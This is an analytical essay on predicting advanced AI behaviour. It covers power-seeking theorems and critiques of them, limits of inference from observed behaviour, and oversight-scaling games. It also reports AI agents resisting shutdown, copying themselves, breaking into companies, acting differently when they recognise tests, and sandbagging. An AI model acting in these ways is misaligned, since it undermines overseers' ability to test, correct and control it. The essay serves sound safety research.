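The scenario included a few predictions for 2025 about how AI models would behave. One was that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The authors mention a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample, but they weren't sure how much it should count, because users had partly prompted it.

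## Predicting subgoals and limits instead of routes

A forecaster who can't identify an AI's plan may still be able to predict what nearly any plan would need, or what no plan could achieve. She doesn't have to list routes to do this, so overlooking one matters less than it would in an attack tree.

In an example on LessWrong, explorers find a giant alien machine and don't know what it is for. They see metal pipes and guess that the builders needed something hard that would keep its shape. They see superconducting cables and guess that the machine moves electrical power with little waste. Builders with almost any purpose would want to avoid wasting power, so the explorers can recognise good engineering without knowing what the machine is for.

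The explorers have the advantage of looking at a finished machine. An engineer in 1900 could have predicted that advanced aliens would need to carry power efficiently, but she would have expected copper cables, because nobody discovered superconductivity until 1911.

### Means that serve many ends

*Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

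Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a similar list of subgoals: survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An AI with a goal for the future is usually more able to achieve it if it is still running then and still has the same goal. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill in a tax return, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

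Bostrom attached exceptions to his list. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might not want to be cleverer if thinking used up time or energy that it needed for something else. Similarly, a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock. And if rivals had already taken all the resources within reach, the agent might be unable to expand. These exceptions count against Yampolskiy's view that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same subgoals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible.

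Even a modest goal can give an AI a reason to want more resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check its count again and again, as long as it had no better use for them. But even a very small downside to checking would make it stop. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake, each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance, and each check has a downside equal to a millionth of what the paperclips are worth to the AI. The AI will then stop after four checks.

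### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the argument into mathematical form. A small example shows how it works. An AI has to choose between two doors. If it takes the left door, it will be shut down for good. The right door leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the AI can settle permanently in whichever it prefers. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a reward for each of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so

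P(the best final state is through the right door) = 3/4.

An AI that always chooses the best final state will avoid shutdown three times in four, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on drawing the rewards in this way. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the largest reward in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. So most assignments favour the right door, whatever the four rewards are.

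They define the *power* of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of being shut down is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of standing in the hallway is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

Their main theorem covers much larger environments, but it has conditions:

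- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent knows which one it is in, and it acts optimally.
- The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so rewards along the way don't count.
- The larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that we can turn the smaller set into part of the larger by swapping the labels of some states.
- The outcomes in these two sets share no states with any other long-run outcome that could be uniquely best.

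If these conditions hold, then for any rewards, at least as many reassignments favour the larger set as the smaller. A related result is that agents of this kind usually avoid being shut down, because a system that has been shut down can't reach any other state. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost can no longer reach thousands of other final states. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

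Turner and colleagues proved only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the reassignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raised this minimum to three-quarters for a small environment like the one with the two doors. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the best choice.

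None of this applies unless the agent cares about the distant future. If the AI at the two doors cares only about its next reward, it compares shutdown with the hallway and ignores the rooms. When we draw the hallway's reward in the same way as the others, the AI chooses shutdown half the time.

### Which goals to count

The figure of three-quarters depends on every assignment of rewards being equally likely, but developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. If they succeed in training a system to value shutdown most whenever they ask for it, it will choose shutdown then, even though 18 of the 24 assignments favour the rooms. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage a harmful kind of power-seeking.

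In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) compares the AI to a man who can help an old woman across the road or rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts would turn him into a robber. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of swapping his values would make him a criminal. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him any more likely to have grown up wanting to commit one.

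Thorstad also suggests replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states that the AI can move among but never leave. Suppose the left door now leads to nine dreams, in which the AI counts sheep, goats and so on. Nine of the 12 final states are now behind the left door, so the same calculation gives a 3/4 chance that the AI will go left. If we trust the calculation, developers can solve the shutdown problem by adding dreams.

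One reply is that a sensible AI would see the nine dreams as practically the same and give them nearly equal rewards. Thorstad sympathises with this, but it undermines the original calculation, which assumed that the three rooms had independent rewards. The rewards may be independent, because the AI can do very different things in each room. But we can't know this without some idea of what the AI cares about, and the argument was supposed to work without one.

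### Useful to have and worth seeking

Even if nearly any AI would be better off with more resources, it may not try to get them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Thorstad says that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that many people pursue money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, so predicting that AI systems will seek some power is a much weaker claim than predicting that they will disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

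People sometimes reply that a superintelligence would bother to get resources because doing so would take it so little effort. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right that an hour's work may matter more to one AI than to another. But the number of hours needed probably does fall as a system becomes more capable, whatever it wants. Gallow himself would have one less reason not to try to make a billion dollars if it took him only an afternoon.

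Gallow tests the hypothesis by giving an imaginary superintelligence random desires and working out which choices they would favour. He uses a lenient standard, counting an option as convergent if the AI has more than a 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. Even so, he finds only three general biases. The AI tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to make choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. For example, an AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to stockpile resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

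The bias towards more choices agrees with Turner and colleagues' result, but more choices don't necessarily mean more power over people. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to deal with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help much with prediction. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, a steelworks would give more power to an agent that wants to build bridges, and a newspaper to one that wants to win elections. This problem doesn't arise when one option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney concludes that the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An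 AI that could control the steelworks, the newspaper and everything else would not have to choose between them, but nobody has yet been able to observe such a system.

### Goal-directed systems and tests of current models

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the assumption in these arguments that the AI pursues its goal consistently. A perfect *utility maximiser* would always take the action that scores best on a single measure. No real system can do all the calculation this requires, and Grace thinks many useful systems may not come close. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house, but we should not expect it to find strange new ways of doing so, let alone to take over a cleaning company.

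Grace also thinks that buyers may prefer systems of this kind, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways. But there is also commercial pressure for systems that work out their own methods, because they save users the trouble of planning.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days looking for new routes, so they were not much like the tidying robot. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026 that the agents also did many things because these might be generally useful. For example, they worked hard to improve their internet infrastructure because it might help the group. This is close to what Omohundro predicted. But most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the group, so we can't assume that current models seek resources whenever they have a task.

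Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments in which AI agents resisted shutdown, misrepresented what they were doing or tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin argues that these systems were pursuing a goal with tools and some awareness of their situation, and rejects a survival instinct as the explanation. Because the experiments used adversarial settings, they show that such behaviour is possible but don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

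It is also hard to tell why a model resists shutdown. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of how readily agents pursue instrumental behaviours, cites work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda on whether the cause is self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, such as recommending that an old system be replaced with a better one except when the model is the old system.

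In other tests, researchers ask a model what it would do. In one scenario from *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo-3, an AI in charge of organising a climate conference notices that influential sceptics plan to attend and might disrupt it. A second language model scores OLMo-3's answer from 0 to 1 for signs of unrequested subgoals. If OLMo-3 proposed to lock the sceptics out, it might be pursuing its goal by any available means, or it might be imitating human organisers described in its training data. Thorstad's evidence has a similar weakness. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if it had tools and a task it couldn't complete honestly.

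### How little a subgoal reveals about the plan

We could be confident that an AI will try to get more computing power without knowing how it will do so. It could steal a password, found a company or persuade its operators to give it more machines. It could also rewrite its own code to run twice as fast, which would be as good as doubling its hardware. Bostrom says we can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent values, but "not the specific actions" by which it would pursue them.

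In the model of the thousand plans, knowing a subgoal barely helps the forecaster predict the AI's plan. Suppose that 900 of the plans involve acquiring resources, including all 20 on her list. If she learns that the AI's plan is one of the 900, she can rule out the other 100, and the chance that the lowest-cost plan is on her list rises from 2% to 20/900, or about 2.2%.

The prediction is more useful to operators than to someone trying to guess the plan. Operators who monitor how much computing power every program uses may notice an AI that is acquiring more of it, even if they never thought of the AI's method.

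### What no agent can do

Some forecasts don't depend on the AI's goals. In the reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Michael Nielsen rules out anything the laws of physics forbid, even if, as people often say, everything they allow will become possible after dominant AI arrives. For example, light takes at least three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so no AI on Earth can respond to an event on Mars in less than six minutes, however intelligent it is.

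The amount of calculation a method requires can also rule it out. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

Bostrom replied to Vinge that we could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction combines a physical limit, the speed of light, with a subgoal, acquiring resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he argues that even an AI that cared only about its home planet might have this subgoal, since it could use distant resources to build better defences. The physical limit is much more secure than the subgoal, because an AI with a short deadline or an easily satisfied goal might never leave Earth.

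Bostrom also suggested predicting the final arrangement of matter from the values of the people who build the superintelligence. There might be only a few plausible sets of values, and he expected the world to settle into a state that contained as much as possible of whatever was valuable under the winning set. This forecast doesn't require predicting the route, but it assumes that the builders succeed in giving the AI their values.

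### Chaos

Barak and Edelman based their doubts about long-range planning on chaos. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), a study for the research group AI Impacts, examines chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. For example, weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about 10 days their forecasts are worse than a guess based on the location's past climate.

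Better instruments don't help as much as one might expect. Suppose that an error in measuring the atmosphere grows tenfold every two days, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown by a factor of F. The forecast lasts for

2 × log₁₀ F days.

If F is 100,000, it lasts 10 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend it to 16 days, and measurements a million times more precise to 22. Even a superintelligence couldn't keep improving measurements forever, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it affects things we can see.

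Chaos often leaves averages predictable. We don't know whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next January, but January will probably be colder than July. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some systems even the averages change unpredictably, though a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, but nobody knows how much this affects the human brain as a whole. If chaos makes important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long period.

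Even if chaos keeps an AI from predicting people's behavior far ahead, the AI might still be able to manipulate them. A driver on a gusty day can't predict how she will need to turn the wheel a minute from now, but she stays on the road by constantly correcting her course. Similarly, an AI that talked to someone every day could adjust to each reaction instead of predicting them all in advance. Chaos is a more serious obstacle when the AI has to commit to a plan months ahead and can't revise it.

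### How exclusions fail

An exclusion can be wrong because of a mechanism that nobody knows about. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly not lit the Earth for as long as 500 million years, because no source of heat he knew of could have lasted that long. It has in fact been shining for more than four billion years, powered by nuclear fusion. The law of conservation of energy, on which he relied, was correct, but his list of heat sources was incomplete. Many exclusions similarly combine a law with a list, and the list is usually the less reliable part. (A strongly uncontainable agent would be one that knew of items missing from ours.)

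An exclusion can also be correct but irrelevant, because the AI can reach its goal without the excluded ability. The calculation about encryption keys rules out trying every key, but an AI might still find a flaw in the cipher or, as in Schneier's PGP example, record what the victim types. No general method can decide for every program whether it halts, yet mathematicians settled the question for every five-state machine. Someone who can't predict the weather for a wedding can still keep the guests dry by hiring a tent.

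An exclusion is more useful for prediction when it covers a result than when it covers only one way of getting it. The speed of light limits how soon an AI on Earth can respond to events on Mars. This limit applies to every known method of sending a signal, so an AI could get round it only by discovering new physics. The rule that nobody can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals is also very secure, but it excludes only one way of getting gold. An AI could also make gold through a nuclear reaction, or buy it.

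Operators who disconnect a computer from the internet rely on this narrower kind of exclusion. The AI can no longer send a message through the cable, but a technician could still carry one out of the building.

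## Predicting from design, past behaviour and weaker models

Forecasts about subgoals and physical limits apply to almost any agent. The people who run a particular AI system usually also know how its developers made it, have records of what it has done, and can compare it with older and weaker models.

### Approving an agent without knowing its moves

IBM's programmers couldn't foresee Deep Blue's moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could conclude that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky uses the title phrase for this kind of reasoning, in which someone approves an agent because of how it chooses, without knowing what it will choose.

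A program's design can support definite forecasts of its behaviour. If a chess program examines every sequence of the next eight moves, it will not overlook a checkmate within those eight, however odd the moves are. Anyone who reads the code can know this without looking at any positions. The code also shows the program's goal. A careful reader could predict, for example, that the program would lose as fast as it could if a misplaced minus sign made it count losses as wins.

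*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers an AI that designs a smarter successor. By Vinge's principle, the first AI can't check what the successor would do in every situation, so it has to judge the design in general terms. Soares and Fallenstein say that programmers could use existing methods to prove that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that an artificial general running a whole war has far more freedom and will think of strategies that nobody listed.

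An AI that trusts its own reasoning can't simply extend that trust to a successor it designs to think much as it does, if both rely on formal proof. Suppose they use the same axioms, and the successor does something only after proving from the axioms that it is safe. To approve this policy in advance, the designer has to prove, for every possible act, "if the axioms prove this act safe, then it is safe". But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that proves "if I can prove P, then P" can also prove P. The designer could therefore prove that every act is safe, including the dangerous ones, so its proofs would be worthless.

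Soares and Fallenstein call this the *Löbian obstacle*. A designer can avoid it by approving only successors that use weaker axioms, but then the axioms get weaker with each generation. They accept that practical agents will reason with probabilities rather than formal proof, but report that many of the same difficulties return in early versions of probabilistic logic. The obstacle matters most to someone who wants near-certainty, but IBM's programmers had good reason to trust Deep Blue's search without proving it sound.

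An AI also has to keep the properties its designers approved. Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that an AI with a desirable property might later have a reason to get rid of it, either by changing itself or by influencing the people who could change it. Deep Blue could do neither, so its programmers had to approve its design only once.

### Why this is hard for trained networks

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search themselves. The developers of a modern language model write a training procedure, choose the data and decide what to reward, and the procedure then sets billions of numbers inside the network. They know what they rewarded, but they can't tell from this alone what rule the network uses to choose.

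Soares and Fallenstein mention a 2002 experiment in which a program was supposed to evolve an electronic circuit that worked as an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. Someone who understood the selection procedure perfectly would have predicted an oscillating signal, but not a radio. A simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant would not have produced this result.

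They also compare our understanding of intelligence with what people once knew about chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer can explain how a practical program approximates that search, and so why she expects it to play well. Nobody can yet explain a language model's decisions in this way. Researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, but knowing that a network represents a concept isn't enough to predict how it will use the concept in a new situation.

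A trained network's design is mostly evidence about what the system was rewarded for. To predict what it will do, developers usually observe its behaviour.

### What past behaviour can rule out

A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. A bear that responded only to cold and a bear that responded only to hunger would behave the same as long as cold and hunger arrived together. We could tell the two bears apart only if cold and hunger came separately, as in a warm winter with no food or a cold one with plenty.

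In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far this problem extends for an AI that chooses its actions using an internal model of the world. They assume that the AI always takes the decision its model rates best, and that it is *grounded* in the environment where people have observed it, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of each possible decision there. The observer also knows these effects but can't see the internal model.

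Then the environment changes. Bellot and colleagues call the AI *weakly predictable* in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose recovery also depends on their blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The AI is about to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work for each type, before the change and according to two possible internal models.

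| Type of patient | Good blood pressure without the second drug? | Works without the second drug | Works with it, by model A | Works with it, by model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 1 | neither | 0 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | both | both | both |
| 5 | no | neither | 1 | 0 |

Without the second drug, the two models predict the same results. In both, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, and the results also match among patients with good blood pressure and among those with poor blood pressure. So we couldn't tell which model the AI has from any record of its earlier decisions and their effects.

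With the second drug, the models disagree about which treatment is better:

- model A: treatment 1 works with probability 0.8, treatment 0 with probability 0.2
- model B: treatment 0 works with probability 0.8, treatment 1 with probability 0.4

An AI with model A will choose treatment 1, and an AI with model B will choose treatment 0. The observer can't rule out either.

The models can differ because nobody has seen how the treatments affect patients of types 2, 3 and 5 when their blood pressure is good. Only 40% of patients had good blood pressure already. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. If we know nothing about the other 60%, treatment 1 could work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so either treatment might be better.

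Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers changes that fix some feature of the environment, as the second drug fixes blood pressure. It says that the observer can rule out a decision if, and only if, some other decision would do better even when we assume the worst about that other decision and the best about the one she wants to rule out. In the medical example, let q be the fraction of patients who already had good blood pressure, and let a and b be the success rates of treatments 1 and 0 among them. The observer can rule out treatment 0 if

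qa > qb + (1 − q).

The left side is the lowest success rate treatment 1 could have among all patients, and the right side is the highest treatment 0 could have. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the inequality holds whenever q is above two-thirds. If 90% of the patients already had good blood pressure, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% and treatment 0 for at most 55%. The observer could then be sure the AI would choose treatment 1. She can predict more when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

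The condition is necessary, so the limit applies to every observer. When the condition fails, there are always two internal models that fit all the evidence but lead to different decisions. Even a superintelligent observer with the same records could not rule out either one. She could still guess well if she had some other reason to think one more likely than the other.

Observing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities. But an observer who knows only that something about the environment will change, and not how, can't rule out any decision.

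### What the theorem assumes about competence

The theorem relies on the AI being competent. An AI that misunderstood the treatments, or sometimes chose the one it thought worse, might give treatment 0 even if 90% of patients already had good blood pressure. Competence makes the AI easier to predict, much as Deep Blue's skill made the results of its games easier to predict.

Bellot and colleagues show how to relax the assumptions, but the forecasts become weaker. If the AI ignores small differences in value, the observer can rule out a decision only when the alternative is better by more than the amount the AI ignores. With the 90% figure, treatment 1 is better by at least 0.35, so the forecast would hold even if the AI ignored fairly large differences. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, the range of possible preferences also widens.

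The observer can predict even less if the AI wants something other than what she measures. Bellot and colleagues imagine that the medical AI is trying to improve its own measure of a patient's progress instead of the intended one. The observer can still learn something from its behaviour if the two measures agree closely, but if she knows nothing about how they are related, she learns nothing about what it will do in new conditions. Developers of a trained network are usually in this position, because they know the reward they used but can't be sure what goal it produced.

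The agents that attacked Hugging Face were wrong about how the scorer worked. They were therefore not grounded in Bellot and colleagues' sense, and Theorem 1 would not have applied to them.

The theorem also requires a complete list of the decisions the AI could make. A forecaster may have watched an AI buy computing power many times and know exactly what each kind of purchase achieves. If the AI then thinks of stealing a password, her records don't cover the effects of doing so, and ruling out some of the purchases doesn't help her predict the theft. The result is therefore most useful for an AI that chooses from a short list, such as approved medicines, and much less useful in a rich domain, where the options are too many to list.

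### Models that recognise tests

Developers get much of their evidence about a model's behaviour from tests. If a model has behaved well in 1,000 independent tests that resemble real use, we can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than three in 1,000 real cases. But the calculation fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. In one experimental run, the rate at which a model did this rose from 2% to 20.6%. The two organisations also found evidence that a model was less likely to act covertly when it believed it was being tested.

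Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 20% of its tests, testers will see it misbehave in 4% of all tests. If a later version recognises 90%, they will see it misbehave in only 0.5%. The model would look eight times safer, though its behaviour in real use had not changed.

To apply the inequality for the medical AI here, let q be the fraction of the records in which the model believed that nobody was testing it. If every record comes from a test that the model recognised, q is zero. The inequality then becomes 0 > 1, which is false, so the observer can't rule out anything. "It never steals passwords" and "it never steals passwords during tests" fit her records equally well, so she needs another reason to prefer one of them, even if she doesn't believe that the model is hiding something.

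The 20.6% figure doesn't measure how often the model recognised a test, because it may sometimes have done so without writing it down. It may also have suspected a test during ordinary use. By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was only part of the difficulty, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were in a test and still broke into another company. A model may also mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Anthropic's models apparently did when they reached the real internet.

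Testers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on records of real use, or they can monitor real use directly. Either would give them some evidence about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. But they would still have few records of the rare situations that worry them most, such as a chance for the model to take control of its own servers.

### A reputation for restraint

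In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash forecast each other's moves while playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's action, and then both chose at the same time from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models didn't see.

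| Forecaster | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error, in points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 | 8% |

(Payne's main text gives the average errors for games without a deadline, but his appendix gives the same figures for all the games.)

The models' forecasts were right more often than not, but it is hard to say how much skill this took. Each model also announced an intended action every turn, though it was free to do something else. GPT-5.2's actions came within 50 points of its announcements 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Assuming that every model would do what it announced would have been about as accurate as the models' forecasts.

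She would also have been wrong when the stakes were highest. Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of conflict, but once a crisis became nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced.

GPT-5.2 was also hard to predict because it played differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost all four games against the other models. With one, it won six out of eight. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

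Gemini made a similar mistake in two games. In one, it cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the simulation then turned into all-out nuclear war. Nobody could have predicted the accident, but the campaign GPT-5.2 chose was already far more aggressive than the attack Gemini predicted.

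Before the last few turns, "GPT-5.2 shows restraint" and "GPT-5.2 shows restraint while it still has time to recover" would have led to much the same forecasts. The deadline made their forecasts differ, just as the second drug did for the two models of the medical AI. Gemini had written that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it didn't change its forecast enough to allow for this.

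Only 12 games had deadlines, and those games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The simulations also don't measure the effect of a large capability gap. Payne describes all three as frontier models, and they made these mistakes about opponents of broadly similar ability.

### How much a capability gap matters

The Maia experiments tested how well a model of weaker players could predict stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) provides less direct evidence by measuring how often a weaker language model can succeed against a stronger one that is trying to defeat it. The researchers had models play four games against each other and worked out how skill in each game changed with a model's general rating, which was based on people's votes about which of two models gave the better answer.

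In chess, a player rated 400 points below her opponent should score about 9%. These are the weaker side's estimated chances at a gap of 400 points in general rating:

| Game | What the weaker side has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
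| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |

Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from curves fitted to the results, rather than by counting games that models played at a gap of 400 points. The figures are for a process that can divide the gap into smaller steps. The chances fall further when the stronger side is even more capable.

The same gap in general ratings produced very different results in different games. The weaker side did best in Debate, because debaters with higher general ratings were no better at misleading the judge. But its 51.7% success rate there is not very encouraging, because a judge who tossed a coin would also be right about half the time.

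A gap in intelligence can also stop mattering once a model has found a strategy that always wins, because becoming more intelligent then gives it no further advantage. Engels and colleagues tested their method on a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. The player who starts can always win by saying "1" and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21.

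A low chance of success doesn't always mean that the weaker side failed to foresee the stronger side's plan. In Backdoor Code, smarter models did better mainly because they more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to notice than those written by weaker models.

In the Wargames, Engels and colleagues listed eight general strategies and had the model that narrated the games rate how much each escaping AI had used them. Stronger and weaker models got roughly similar ratings. This is some evidence that people could predict the *kind* of strategy a somewhat stronger model would try. But the evidence comes from stories told by language models, which often reused material. A fictional scientist named Dr Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the transcripts. A model that had to escape from a real company might act quite differently.

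### Why capability is easier to predict than strategy

A forecaster can sometimes judge how capable a new model is without being able to predict what it will do. In October 2026, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested a way to do this when a model gets every benchmark question right, so its score no longer distinguishes it from other good models.

The researchers took questions that the three best models from an earlier six-month period had all answered correctly. They showed a language model pairs of correct solutions, one from a new model and one from an older one, and had it judge the models' relative ability from them. They used these judgments to estimate how well the new model would do on harder questions, which the judge had not seen.

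Across 16 new models and four fields, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. That baseline is easy to beat, since newer models are usually better. More impressively, the error of pairwise judging did not grow as the new models pulled further ahead of the best older one, while the errors of the other methods did.

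*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) found that strength also carries over between games. The study used 50 new computer-generated card games, so that no model could have memorised how to play them. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches, and their ranking predicted how well they would do in other games they had never seen, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. A forecaster could use the ranking to pick the likely winner of a new game without knowing any of the moves.

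Capability is easier to predict than strategy partly because it is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks of a certain kind, and its successes are independent. On 1,000 new tasks, it will almost certainly solve between 65% and 75%, though a forecaster may have no idea which ones it will fail. But an AI trying to get more computing power may need only one plan, and the forecaster has to predict that particular plan.

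Another reason is that a player often benefits from making its strategy hard to predict, as the smuggler did, whereas a model that is only trying to solve a mathematics problem doesn't benefit from surprising the person measuring its ability.

The averages are less reliable when a new kind of model appears. Pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of the ten half-years tested in mathematics and science. Its worst failure came in early 2025, when it underestimated the mathematical ability of the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The average squared error for these models was 6.20, against 0.24 for other models released in the same period. Hiding the long reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37.

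Even within a familiar kind of model, a high average can hide particular weaknesses. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models' relative strengths varied considerably between games, so the best model overall was not always the best at a given game. A model with a reason to look weak could also solve easy problems clumsily on purpose. The judge would then be comparing solutions chosen to mislead it, and predicting the model's capability would involve the same difficulties as predicting its strategy.
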